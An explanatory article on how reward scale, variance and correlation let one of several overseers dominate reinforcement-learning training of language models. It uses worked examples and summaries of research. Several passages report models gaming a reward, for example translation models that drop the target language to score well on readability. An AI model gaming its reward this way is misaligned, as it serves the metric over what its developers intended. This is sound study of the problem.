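# How reward scale, variance and feedback frequency let one overseer dominate the training of an AI system

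## How several overseers train one model, and what it means for one to dominate

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains an AI model by scoring its responses and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Chatbot developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. An overseer is any source of these scores, such as a person, an automatic check that code runs, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgements to give responses a numerical score.

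Many AI systems are trained by more than one overseer. Meta's language model Llama 2 was trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) used a dozen, one each for qualities such as factuality, empathy and conciseness. The training algorithm needs a single number per response, so developers usually multiply each overseer's score by a weight and add up the results. These weights only partly determine whose objective the model ends up learning.

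### From a score to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasp nest under the roof. The model in training, called the policy, gives each possible response a probability. It samples four responses, each equally likely. Overseer A scores them for helpfulness and overseer B for safety, both on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Response | A | B | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
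| 1. Full instructions, no warnings | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Full instructions with precautions | 3 | 3 | 6 | +1 |
| 3. Brief advice, mostly to call a professional | 2 | 4 | 6 | +1 |
| 4. A muddled answer with one risky tip | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

The total is the weighted sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

$$R(x,y) = w_A\, r_A(x,y) + w_B\, r_B(x,y),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two overseers' scores and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights, both 1 in the table. *DVAO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, describes this kind of combination as the usual solution. In practice the weights are a line in a configuration file: a code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives correctness a weight of 1.0 and format a weight of 0.5.

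Next the algorithm subtracts a baseline, in this case the average total of 5. What remains is the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the baseline. The policy-gradient update then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(R(x,y_i) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled responses, $b(x)$ is the baseline, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives response $y_i$. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes that response more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The update therefore pushes the probabilities of responses 2 and 3 up and that of response 4 down, while response 1 contributes nothing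 to the update.

Subtracting the baseline makes the update less erratic. Without it, the update would raise the probability of all four responses, some more than others, and the right ones would come to be favoured only over many samples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. The probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on every response cancels out on average.

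The baseline also matters for the contest between overseers. With the group average as baseline, the advantage splits into two parts:

$$w_A\,(r_A - \bar r_A) + w_B\,(r_B - \bar r_B),$$

where the bars mark each overseer's own average over the four responses. Only departures from that average reach the policy. If B gave every response a score of 100, the totals and the baseline would both rise by 100 and B would have no effect on this update at all, whatever its weight.

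### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Two algorithms built on this update come up often in this subject. The first, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes several small steps on each batch of responses. To avoid overshooting, it measures how probable each piece of the policy's text is under the new parameters, relative to the old ones. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, the piece stops contributing to the update. PPO also trains a second network to predict the reward still to come, and uses that prediction as its baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI used PPO-style training for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

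Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 of them in that paper's experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

In the wasp example, the totals have a standard deviation of about 1.22, so the four advantages become 0, +0.82, +0.82 and −1.63. With several overseers, $R_i$ is normally the weighted total, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales every overseer's contribution by the same factor and doesn't change the balance between them.

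Both algorithms usually come with a penalty for straying too far from the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity they then maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the frozen earlier model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the earlier model. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. PPO implementations typically subtract this penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term, outside the advantage. Lambert notes that many set-ups for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off. Where it is on, A and B compete with the pull toward the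 starting point as well as with each other.

### Three meanings of domination

If A marks out of 40 instead of 4 but keeps the same opinions, its scores for the four wasp responses become 40, 30, 20 and 10. B still gives 1, 3, 4 and 2, and both weights are still 1, so the totals are 41, 33, 24 and 12. A now dominates in three senses that are easy to confuse.

Response 1 has the highest combined reward, and it is A's favourite and B's least favourite. It is therefore the target of training, the response a perfect optimizer would end up producing.

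The updates follow A's scores. Before any rescaling, the advantages are +13.5, +5.5, −3.5 and −15.5, which rank the four responses in the same order as A does.

Training makes the model better for A and worse for B. A policy that gives each response a quarter of the time earns an average of 25 from A and 2.5 from B. If training runs with no KL penalty until the policy always gives response 1, A's average rises to 40 and B's falls to 1.

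An overseer can dominate in one of these senses but not in another. A second prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, where the accurate answer is mostly the safe one too. A again gives four responses 40, 30, 20 and 10, and B gives them 3, 4, 2 and 1, so the overseers disagree only about which of the first two is best. The totals are 43, 34, 22 and 11, and the updates follow A's ranking all the way to response 1. B's average still rises from 2.5 to 3, although it would have reached 4 had B trained the model alone. A chart of B's scores during training would show only the improvement.

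One overseer can also determine the target while another determines the updates, because the policy learns only from responses it samples. Suppose A gives 100 to one unusual response that the policy almost never writes, and 5 to everything else. The combined reward is highest for that response, but in nearly every batch A's scores are all equal, so the updates follow B's scores.

Two experiments show the difference between dominated updates and a damaged model. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese with two rewards. One was BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, and the other rewarded a low score on TRank, a measure of how hard a text is to read. TRank improved from −2.44 to −2.98, but BLEURT fell from 0.69 to 0.62. The model had found a shortcut, which was to avoid Chinese altogether. The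 share of its outputs that did so rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. A separate AI judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 33.2% of the time.

The researchers then added a heavy penalty to TRank for any output not in Chinese and trained again. By their account, GRPO still concentrated on TRank, whose penalized scores fluctuated more than BLEURT's. They inferred this from the fluctuation and did not directly measure each reward's share in the updates. This time TRank improved from 1.39 to −0.66, BLEURT barely rose, from 0.69 to 0.70, and the judge preferred the trained model 71.5% of the time. Accuracy no longer fell, apparently without any rebalancing of the two rewards, because the penalty removed the benefit of gaming readability.

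Research papers also use "dominated" to describe policies, with a different meaning. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) calls a policy nondominated if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A nondominated policy can still serve only one overseer. For example, the policy that always gives response 1 to the wasp question is nondominated because any change would lower A's score.

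### Nominal and effective weight

In every example so far, both nominal weights (the multipliers a designer assigns) were 1. A nominal weight means little on its own because its effect depends on the units of the scores. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the example of a vacuuming robot that is rewarded for square feet cleaned and penalized for kilowatt-hours used. We can't tell what a weight of 1 on each would mean without knowing how large those numbers tend to be.

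The effective weight is the share an overseer actually has in the updates. Psychometricians met the same problem decades ago when they added up test scores, and Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace a definition to Stanley and Wang in 1968. Applied to overseer A, it is

$$e_A = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_A r_A,\; R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)},$$

with the covariance and variance taken over the responses under comparison. The effective weights of all the overseers sum to 1.

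| Case (nominal weights 1 and 1) | Effective weight of A | Effective weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| Wasp prompt, both mark out of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wasp prompt, A marks out of 40 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| Rice prompt, A marks out of 40 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Paruolo and colleagues object to this measure because it can be negative, which a proper share cannot be, and they prefer a statistic that is never negative. For training, the sign is useful because it predicts which way B's average score first moves. If the policy starts out equally likely to give each response and can adjust each probability separately, the first small update changes B's average score in the direction of B's effective weight, so the score falls on the wasp prompt and rises on the rice prompt. This rule is only approximate for a real network, which shares its parameters across responses.

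Rescaling the scores to a common spread does not fully restore the nominal weights either. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates faculty members by an equally weighted average of publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, with no correlation, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the ratings and each of the others for one ninth. (The preprint prints 1/63 for the smaller share, which does not fit the variances it gives.) If the dean then gives all three the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the effective weights are about 0.23 for publications and 0.39 for each of the other two. Similarly, two overseers that tend to agree reinforce each other at the expense of a third. Beauducel and Kock (2026) make the general point in *Purely analytic composites* that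 equal weights on standardized scores do not guarantee equal contributions.

Reducing the weight of an overseer that wrongly dominates training can help less than expected. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that changing the weights shifted when a secondary reward took over during training but left the end state much the same. Williams, however, compared seven ways of combining scores, including a weighted sum, the median and the single worst score, and found that the resulting models' win rates against one another differed by no more than noise. This may be because some of the overseers' judgements correlated fairly strongly, and weights matter less when overseers agree. Williams did not test that explanation, and the comparison used GPT-2-medium, a very small model by current standards.

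Five properties of the feedback make an overseer's effective weight differ from its nominal weight. Magnitude is the size of the overseer's scores, and so how much reward the policy loses when it gives up what that overseer prefers. Spread is the standard deviation of its scores over the responses being compared. An overseer that scores them all alike has no effect on the update, as happened with B when it gave everything 100. Noise is the part of the spread that reflects no real difference in what the overseer values, so it changes the policy without teaching it anything. Coverage is the share of prompts, episodes or comparisons on which the overseer gives feedback. Density is the number of times it gives reward within one episode. A safety check that runs once at the end of a long task contributes one term to the total, while a helpfulness score after each of twenty steps contributes twenty.

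## Magnitude: how the size of the scores sets the trade-off between overseers

Adding two overseers' scores fixes the rate at which a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. With nominal weights of 1, a response that loses one point from overseer A keeps the same total if it gains one point from overseer B. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends on how much a point means on each scale.

Suppose A scores responses from 0 to 1, B scores them from 0 to 10, and the policy has two responses to choose from.

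| Response | A (0 to 1) | B (0 to 10) | Raw sum | Sum with both on a 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |

The raw sum favours response 2. A places the two responses at opposite ends of its scale, so its preference for response 1 is as strong as it can be. B prefers response 2 by only two points, a fifth of its range, but two points is more than A's entire range. Dividing B's scores by 10 reverses the result.

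A designer could cause the same reversal by changing the weights. Response 1 wins whenever A's weight is more than twice B's. Only the product of weight and score enters the total, so giving A a weight of 10 ranks the responses exactly as dividing B's scores by 10 does.

Rescaling both overseers' scores to run from 0 to 1 also sets a trade-off, because it treats A's full range as worth the same as B's. That is a reasonable default when nobody knows what a point is worth, but it may be wrong. If A checks spelling and B checks for the risk of injury, a designer may want two points from B to outweigh A's full range. And if both overseers estimate the cost of a response in dollars, the raw sum is already correct and rescaling would distort it.

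A difference in reward scale can override weights that strongly favor one objective. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three actions, each rewarded on two objectives. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the policy settled on the action best for the heavily weighted objective. When the researchers multiplied the other objective's rewards by 20 without changing the weights, the policy switched to the action best for that objective, whose effective weight was now 0.1 × 20 = 2. They saw a similar effect in a simulated humanoid that earned reward for running fast and lost reward for using energy. When they made the energy penalty ten times larger, policies trained on weighted sums no longer achieved high running rewards.

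### Shifts cancel and multipliers do not

An overseer's scale can differ from another's in its zero point as well as in the size of its units. Subtracting the baseline removes the first difference but not the second. If an overseer replaces each score $r$ for a prompt with $c\,r + d$, each score's departure from the average becomes

$$(c\,r + d) - (c\,\bar r + d) = c\,(r - \bar r).$$

The constant $d$ has gone and the multiplier $c$ remains.

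In the example above, B's scores of 4 and 6 differ from their average by −1 and +1. Adding 90 points to both scores doesn't change these differences, but multiplying both by 10 increases them to −10 and +10. A high average score therefore gives an overseer no influence by itself.

The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for every response to one prompt. Subramanian, Pan and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *PackFlow* when they trained a model to propose crystal structures. They rewarded low energy, but total energy grows with the amount of material, so raw energies are hard to compare between different crystals. They used GRPO and built each group from candidate packings of a single crystal, so each candidate was compared only with others that had the same contents.

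Some bonuses look like constants but change the differences between responses. A bonus for citing a source raises the scores of only the responses that cite one, and a bonus for every step of a task favors longer attempts because they collect it more often. Even a true constant can temporarily disrupt PPO. If an overseer's scores suddenly jump by 90, the updates become erratic until the baseline network learns the new level.

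### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty in place, it is possible to write down exactly which policy the combined reward favours. For one prompt, that policy maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

while its probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to every response's probability must equal the same constant $\lambda$:

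$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta = \lambda.$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w_A r_A(x,y) + w_B r_B(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use the same exponential form with a hard limit on the divergence instead of a penalty.

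The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each overseer's scores multiply a response's starting probability by a separate factor, $\exp(w_A r_A/\beta)$ for A and $\exp(w_B r_B/\beta)$ for B. Adding a constant to all of an overseer's scores multiplies that overseer's factor by the same amount for every response, and this cancels when dividing by $Z(x)$. Doubling B's scores squares B's factor, because $\exp(2 w_B r_B/\beta) = \exp(w_B r_B/\beta)^2$.

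Suppose the two responses from before are the only ones possible, and both weights and $\beta$ equal 1. A prefers response 1 by one point, which multiplies the odds of response 1 against response 2 by $e^1$, or about 2.7. B prefers response 2 by two points, which multiplies the odds in the other direction by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If B moves to a scale from 0 to 20 without changing its opinions, its scores become 8 and 12, which squares its factor to $e^4$, or about 55.

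The table shows the probability of response 1 at the optimum for two models, one that started out giving it 50% of the time and one that started at 90%.

| Scores | Lead of response 2 in total reward | Response 1, starting from 50% | Response 1, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 | 27% | 77% |
| B doubled | 3 | 5% | 31% |
| A and B both doubled | 2 | 12% | 55% |
| Both on a 0-to-1 scale | −0.8 | 69% | 95% |

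Doubling both overseers' scores does not change the exchange rate between them, but it weakens the relative effect of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If both overseers' scores grew tenfold, a response that the model originally gave 90% of the time would fall to about 0.04%. A developer who shrinks one overseer's scores to rebalance the total also makes the penalty relatively stronger, and may need to lower $\beta$ to compensate.

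These figures assume perfect optimization, which real training does not reach, and rewards that enter the objective at their original size. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any multiplier on the whole reward, so such a multiplier usually cannot weaken the penalty.

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) reports that a model's performance at writing laboratory protocols stayed highly stable when its developers changed the scale of the whole reward. They compared four versions, including one that ran from 0 to 2.5 instead of 0 to 1 and one with equal positive and negative ranges. They suggest that their method would therefore cope with tasks where reward scales differ. The experiment does not support that for tasks with several overseers, because no version changed the scale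 of one component relative to the others.

### Units and hand-written scales

When an overseer measures a physical quantity, the choice of unit sets the scale of its scores. A robot's energy penalty is 3.6 million times larger in joules than in kilowatt-hours for the same energy use. The crystal model in *PackFlow* had one reward for low energy and another for low forces on the atoms. Subramanian and colleagues note that mixing such raw rewards typically means tuning scaling factors by hand so that neither dominates.

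Hand-written rewards have whatever range their author chose. In the games that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses to train cooperative agents, a beam carries a 50-point penalty in one game and a lever carries a 1-point penalty in another. A single weight would not have the same effect in both, so the researchers standardize the scores before combining them. Rewards for the same task can also differ in scale. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares a reward based only on whether the answer is right with others that add points for format, give partial credit or score each reasoning step. Because the raw values are not comparable, the paper also reports a rescaled reward and, where possible, accuracy.

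When a language model is the overseer, its instructions set the range of scores it can give. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tests how sensitive such scorers are to the rating scale, using unsigned scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 20. The best and worst possible scores are 2 points apart on the shortest scale and 20 apart on the longest, so a developer who switched from the shortest to the longest and added the raw scores to another overseer's would give the model up to ten times as much influence on the total. The researchers avoid this problem in their comparisons by rescaling every score to between 0 and 1.

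Many current systems combine a hand-written check with a learned or computed score. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains an image generator, pairs a learned preference score with a checklist that scores faithfulness to the prompt as 0 or 1. It reports that when rewards have very different scales, their relative weights are extremely hard to tune.

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems without an answer key, using two rewards computed from the model's own output. One was the share of sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, which lies between 0 and 1. The other, self-certainty, measured how far the model's predictions for the next piece of text were from treating every piece in its vocabulary as equally likely. When the researchers added the two rewards before normalizing, they measured that self-certainty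 dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. The gradient depends on the spread of the scores within a group, which a larger scale widens. Because the size of self-certainty depends on the vocabulary, moving to a model with a different vocabulary could change the trade-off between the two rewards even if their weights stayed the same.

### The raw outputs of reward models

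Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. The standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the two scores into a probability that response $i$ beats response $j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves this probability unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is less arbitrary, because a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning and a gap of 2 to 88%. In principle, then, the human judgements determine how far apart the scores should be.

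In practice, preference labels only loosely determine the scale of a reward model's scores. If annotators always prefer one response in a pair, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the training loss, so no finite gap is large enough. The scale then depends on how long training runs and how clear-cut the examples are, while inconsistent labels compress it. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, found that ordinary reward models tend to give extreme scores for similar reasons. They also trained copies of one small language model on different sets of human preferences and ran them on the same test examples. The mean and variance of the scores differed considerably between the copies.

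Among widely used reward models the differences are much larger. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of sentences about 60 occupations. The sentences in each pair differed only in a pronoun, such as whether a technician's customer was "he" or "she". For each occupation, the researchers measured the average gap between the scores of the female and male versions in the model's raw units, then averaged the size of those gaps. The last column in the table follows from the log-odds they report.

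| Reward model | Average size of the gap | Pairs in which the female version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.002 | 51% |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.072 | 60% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 0.293 | 47% |
| Skywork-8B | 1.253 | 27% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 26.975 | 65% |

The largest gap is more than 10,000 times the smallest. The researchers attribute Eurus's figure to its unbounded scale rather than an unusually strong bias. Some of the spread may reflect real differences in bias, since ArmoRM showed almost no preference in either direction. InternLM2 and Eurus are a fairer comparison because they favoured the female version about equally often. Eurus's gaps were still about 375 times larger than InternLM2's.

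A developer would not discover this from the models' accuracy. All five do well on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, and multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which response scores higher. Researchers who compare the sizes of the scores have to account for scale explicitly. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) converted each of their ten reward models' scores to a range from 0 to 1, then searched for the responses on which pairs of models disagreed most. Without the conversion, a model with much larger scores could have almost entirely determined which cases counted as disagreements.

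Training on a raw sum has no such safeguard. With the weight and $\beta$ both equal to 1, InternLM2's average gap of 0.072 would multiply the odds between two responses by about 1.07, while Eurus's would multiply them by about 500 billion. If these gaps are at all typical of the two models' scores, replacing InternLM2 with Eurus at the same weight would change the overseer's influence from barely noticeable to almost total.

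## Variance: the overseer whose scores differ most steers the update

A larger scale gives an overseer more influence because it usually makes the scores differ by more. But an overseer can have a large scale and use very little of it. Suppose one overseer marks out of 100 and gives four responses 70, 71, 70 and 71, while another marks out of 10 and gives them 2, 9, 4 and 7. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first overseer's scores and 2.7 for the second's. Adding the two sets of scores gives totals of 72, 80, 74 and 78, which rank the responses in the same order as the second overseer does.

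### How closely the advantage follows each overseer

Ichihara and colleagues derived a formula for how closely GRPO's advantage follows each overseer's scores. Let $r_i$ be the score from overseer $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its spread over the sampled responses. If each overseer has a nominal weight of 1, the total reward is $R = \sum_i r_i$, and the advantage is $\hat A = (R - \bar R)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of $R$.

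Subtracting the average does not change a covariance, and dividing by $\sigma$ divides the covariance by $\sigma$. Because $R$ is a sum, its covariance with $r_i$ is the variance of $r_i$ plus the covariances of $r_i$ with every other overseer's scores:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, \hat A) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, R) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_j)\Big).$$

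A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, since GRPO has just standardized it, so only $\sigma_i$ remains to divide by:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i, \hat A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

This is the paper's Theorem 1, which assumes infinitely many sampled responses. In a real group, the formula holds with the group's own variances and covariances, so the correlation varies between groups. The formula also applies to Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, because dividing all of a group's advantages by the same number doesn't change the correlation.

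When the overseers' scores are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Ichihara and colleagues simulated two such overseers with spreads of 1 and 5. The total has a spread of $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$, so the overseers' scores have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with it. Squaring these gives the effective weights, 0.04 and 0.96.

An overseer's nominal weight multiplies the spread of its scores, so $w_i\sigma_i$ replaces $\sigma_i$. The table shows the effect of raising the weight of overseer A, whose spread is 1, while overseer B, whose spread is 5, stays at a weight of 1.

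| Nominal weight of A | A's correlation with the advantage | B's correlation with the advantage | Effective weight of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Doubling A's weight, which looks like a strong statement of priority, raises its effective weight only to 14%.

Disagreement between the overseers makes A's position worse. If their scores have a correlation of −0.5 and both weights are 1, A's correlation with the advantage drops from 0.20 to −0.33, so the update tends to favour responses that A scored poorly. A's correlation with the advantage becomes negative when the correlation between the overseers falls below $-\sigma_A/\sigma_B$, which here is −0.2. The more B's scores vary relative to A's, the less disagreement this takes.

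### When every response gets the same score

Even a strict overseer has no effect on the update when it gives every response the same score. For example, a safety checker might give 1 to responses that pass and 0 to those that fail. If a share $p$ of the sampled responses passes, the standard deviation of its scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a group of eight, that is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one passes, and 0 when all eight fail or all eight pass.

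When all eight responses to a prompt are unsafe, the checker gives each one its lowest score, so it contributes nothing to the update at any weight. The whole spread of the total then comes from the helpfulness overseer's scores. GRPO divides by that spread, so even small differences in helpfulness produce full-sized advantages, and the update trains the model toward the most helpful of the unsafe responses.

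This is common early in training. If the policy writes a safe response to some prompt 1% of the time, a group of eight responses will contain no safe one about 92% of the time. A checker that gave partial credit, scoring a mildly risky answer above a dangerous one, would affect many more of these updates.

The spread of an overseer's scores also changes as the policy learns. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to call software tools, using a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. The correctness reward rose quickly and levelled off after 25 to 30 training steps. The format reward stayed near zero during that rise and began to climb only afterwards. As each reward levelled off, its scores became more alike, so influence can pass from one overseer to another even if nobody changes the weight on either reward.

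He et al. tracked this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is easy to compute but a poor measure of influence on the update. If an overseer's average score rises from 1 to 5 while its standard deviation stays at 0.5, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the overseer contributes as much to the update as before. Correctness scores also had a range six times as wide as format scores, so they could have a much smaller coefficient and still vary as much as the format scores did.

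### Translation into readable Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues used a translation experiment to test how a difference in spread affects a trained model. Besides the English–Chinese runs, they trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese: Sarashina, which specializes in Japanese, and versions of Qwen and Llama. They trained on the 2021 to 2023 sets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, and tested on the 2024 set, with eight sampled responses per prompt.

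One reward was again BLEURT, for accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The researchers added the two with equal weights. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a language model that played no part in training, compare each trained model's translations with the untrained model's, considering both accuracy and readability. Their own method, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward separately before adding them.

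| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
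| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. A developer could not have predicted this from the average scores, because untrained Llama averaged 0.65 on one reward and 0.67 on the other. The spreads differed much more. Across the four kinds of text in the test set, the standard deviation of jReadability, the readability reward, was between two and three and a half times that of BLEURT, the accuracy reward. Those figures compare translations of different texts, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same text, but readability also had the larger spread during Sarashina's training.

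With a ratio of three and no correlation between the rewards, the formula gives readability a correlation of 0.95 with the advantage and accuracy 0.32. That alone would slow the improvement in accuracy but not reverse it. But the researchers found a negative correlation between the two rewards when training with MO-GRPO. At a ratio of three, any correlation below −0.33 makes the updates push accuracy down.

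Llama's readability score rose partly because the model stopped writing in Japanese. Asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home into Japanese, the GRPO-trained model returned a simpler sentence in English. That sentence scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. The MO-GRPO-trained model produced a Japanese translation, which scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The English sentence had the higher raw total, so readability dominated the training objective as well as the updates.

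Sarashina's result is less clear-cut. Its accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.62, but 66% of the time the judge still preferred its translations to those of the untrained model, apparently because the gain in readability outweighed the loss in accuracy. The harm also varied with the model in two larger tests. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy at 0.68 while its readability rose from 0.66 to 0.69, whereas Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57.

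Sampling more responses made the imbalance worse. A larger group gives a better estimate of the total reward, but the total is still unbalanced. With Sarashina, increasing the group size from two responses to four and then six raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.83 to 0.87 and lowered its accuracy from 0.67 to 0.65 to 0.64.

Dr. GRPO did much less damage than GRPO in Japanese, which is harder to explain because the formula gives both methods the same correlations. The likely reason is that training with Dr. GRPO changed the model less. The Japanese readability scores had a spread of around 0.2, so without GRPO's division by the spread, the advantages were about a fifth as large, while the KL penalty kept its full strength. The English–Chinese results fit this explanation. The Chinese readability scores had a spread of 1 or more, so the division mattered little, and Dr. GRPO's win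 rate on Llama was 28.3%, about five points below GRPO's. Ichihara and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Vanishing gradients

Low spread also limits how fast an overseer can train a model by itself. For one prompt, the gradient of overseer $i$'s expected score is

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - \bar r_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its length:

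$$\|g_i\| \;\le\; \sigma_i\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}.$$

The square root depends on the policy, not the overseer, so an overseer whose scores barely differ on a prompt can produce only a small gradient there.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) establishes a similar result for language models and extends it to PPO. When the rewards for a prompt have little spread, the gradient vanishes even if the average reward is far from the best possible, so a model can be stuck on a prompt it handles badly. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with little spread remain negligible relative to the others. Likewise, Adam rescales the overseers' combined gradient, so it cannot restore the share of the overseer whose scores have the smaller spread.

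Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out the consequence for training time. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to both the reward used in training and the true quality it is meant to represent. The proof assumes exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, but real training has neither.

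Their experiments suggest that the effect holds without those assumptions. They treated ArmoRM, the reward model with the smallest gaps in the earlier comparison, as the true measure of quality, and trained five other reward models to imitate its preferences. They made a sixth from ArmoRM by shrinking the differences between its scores but keeping their order, so it still ranked every pair of responses correctly. They then put all six on a common scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

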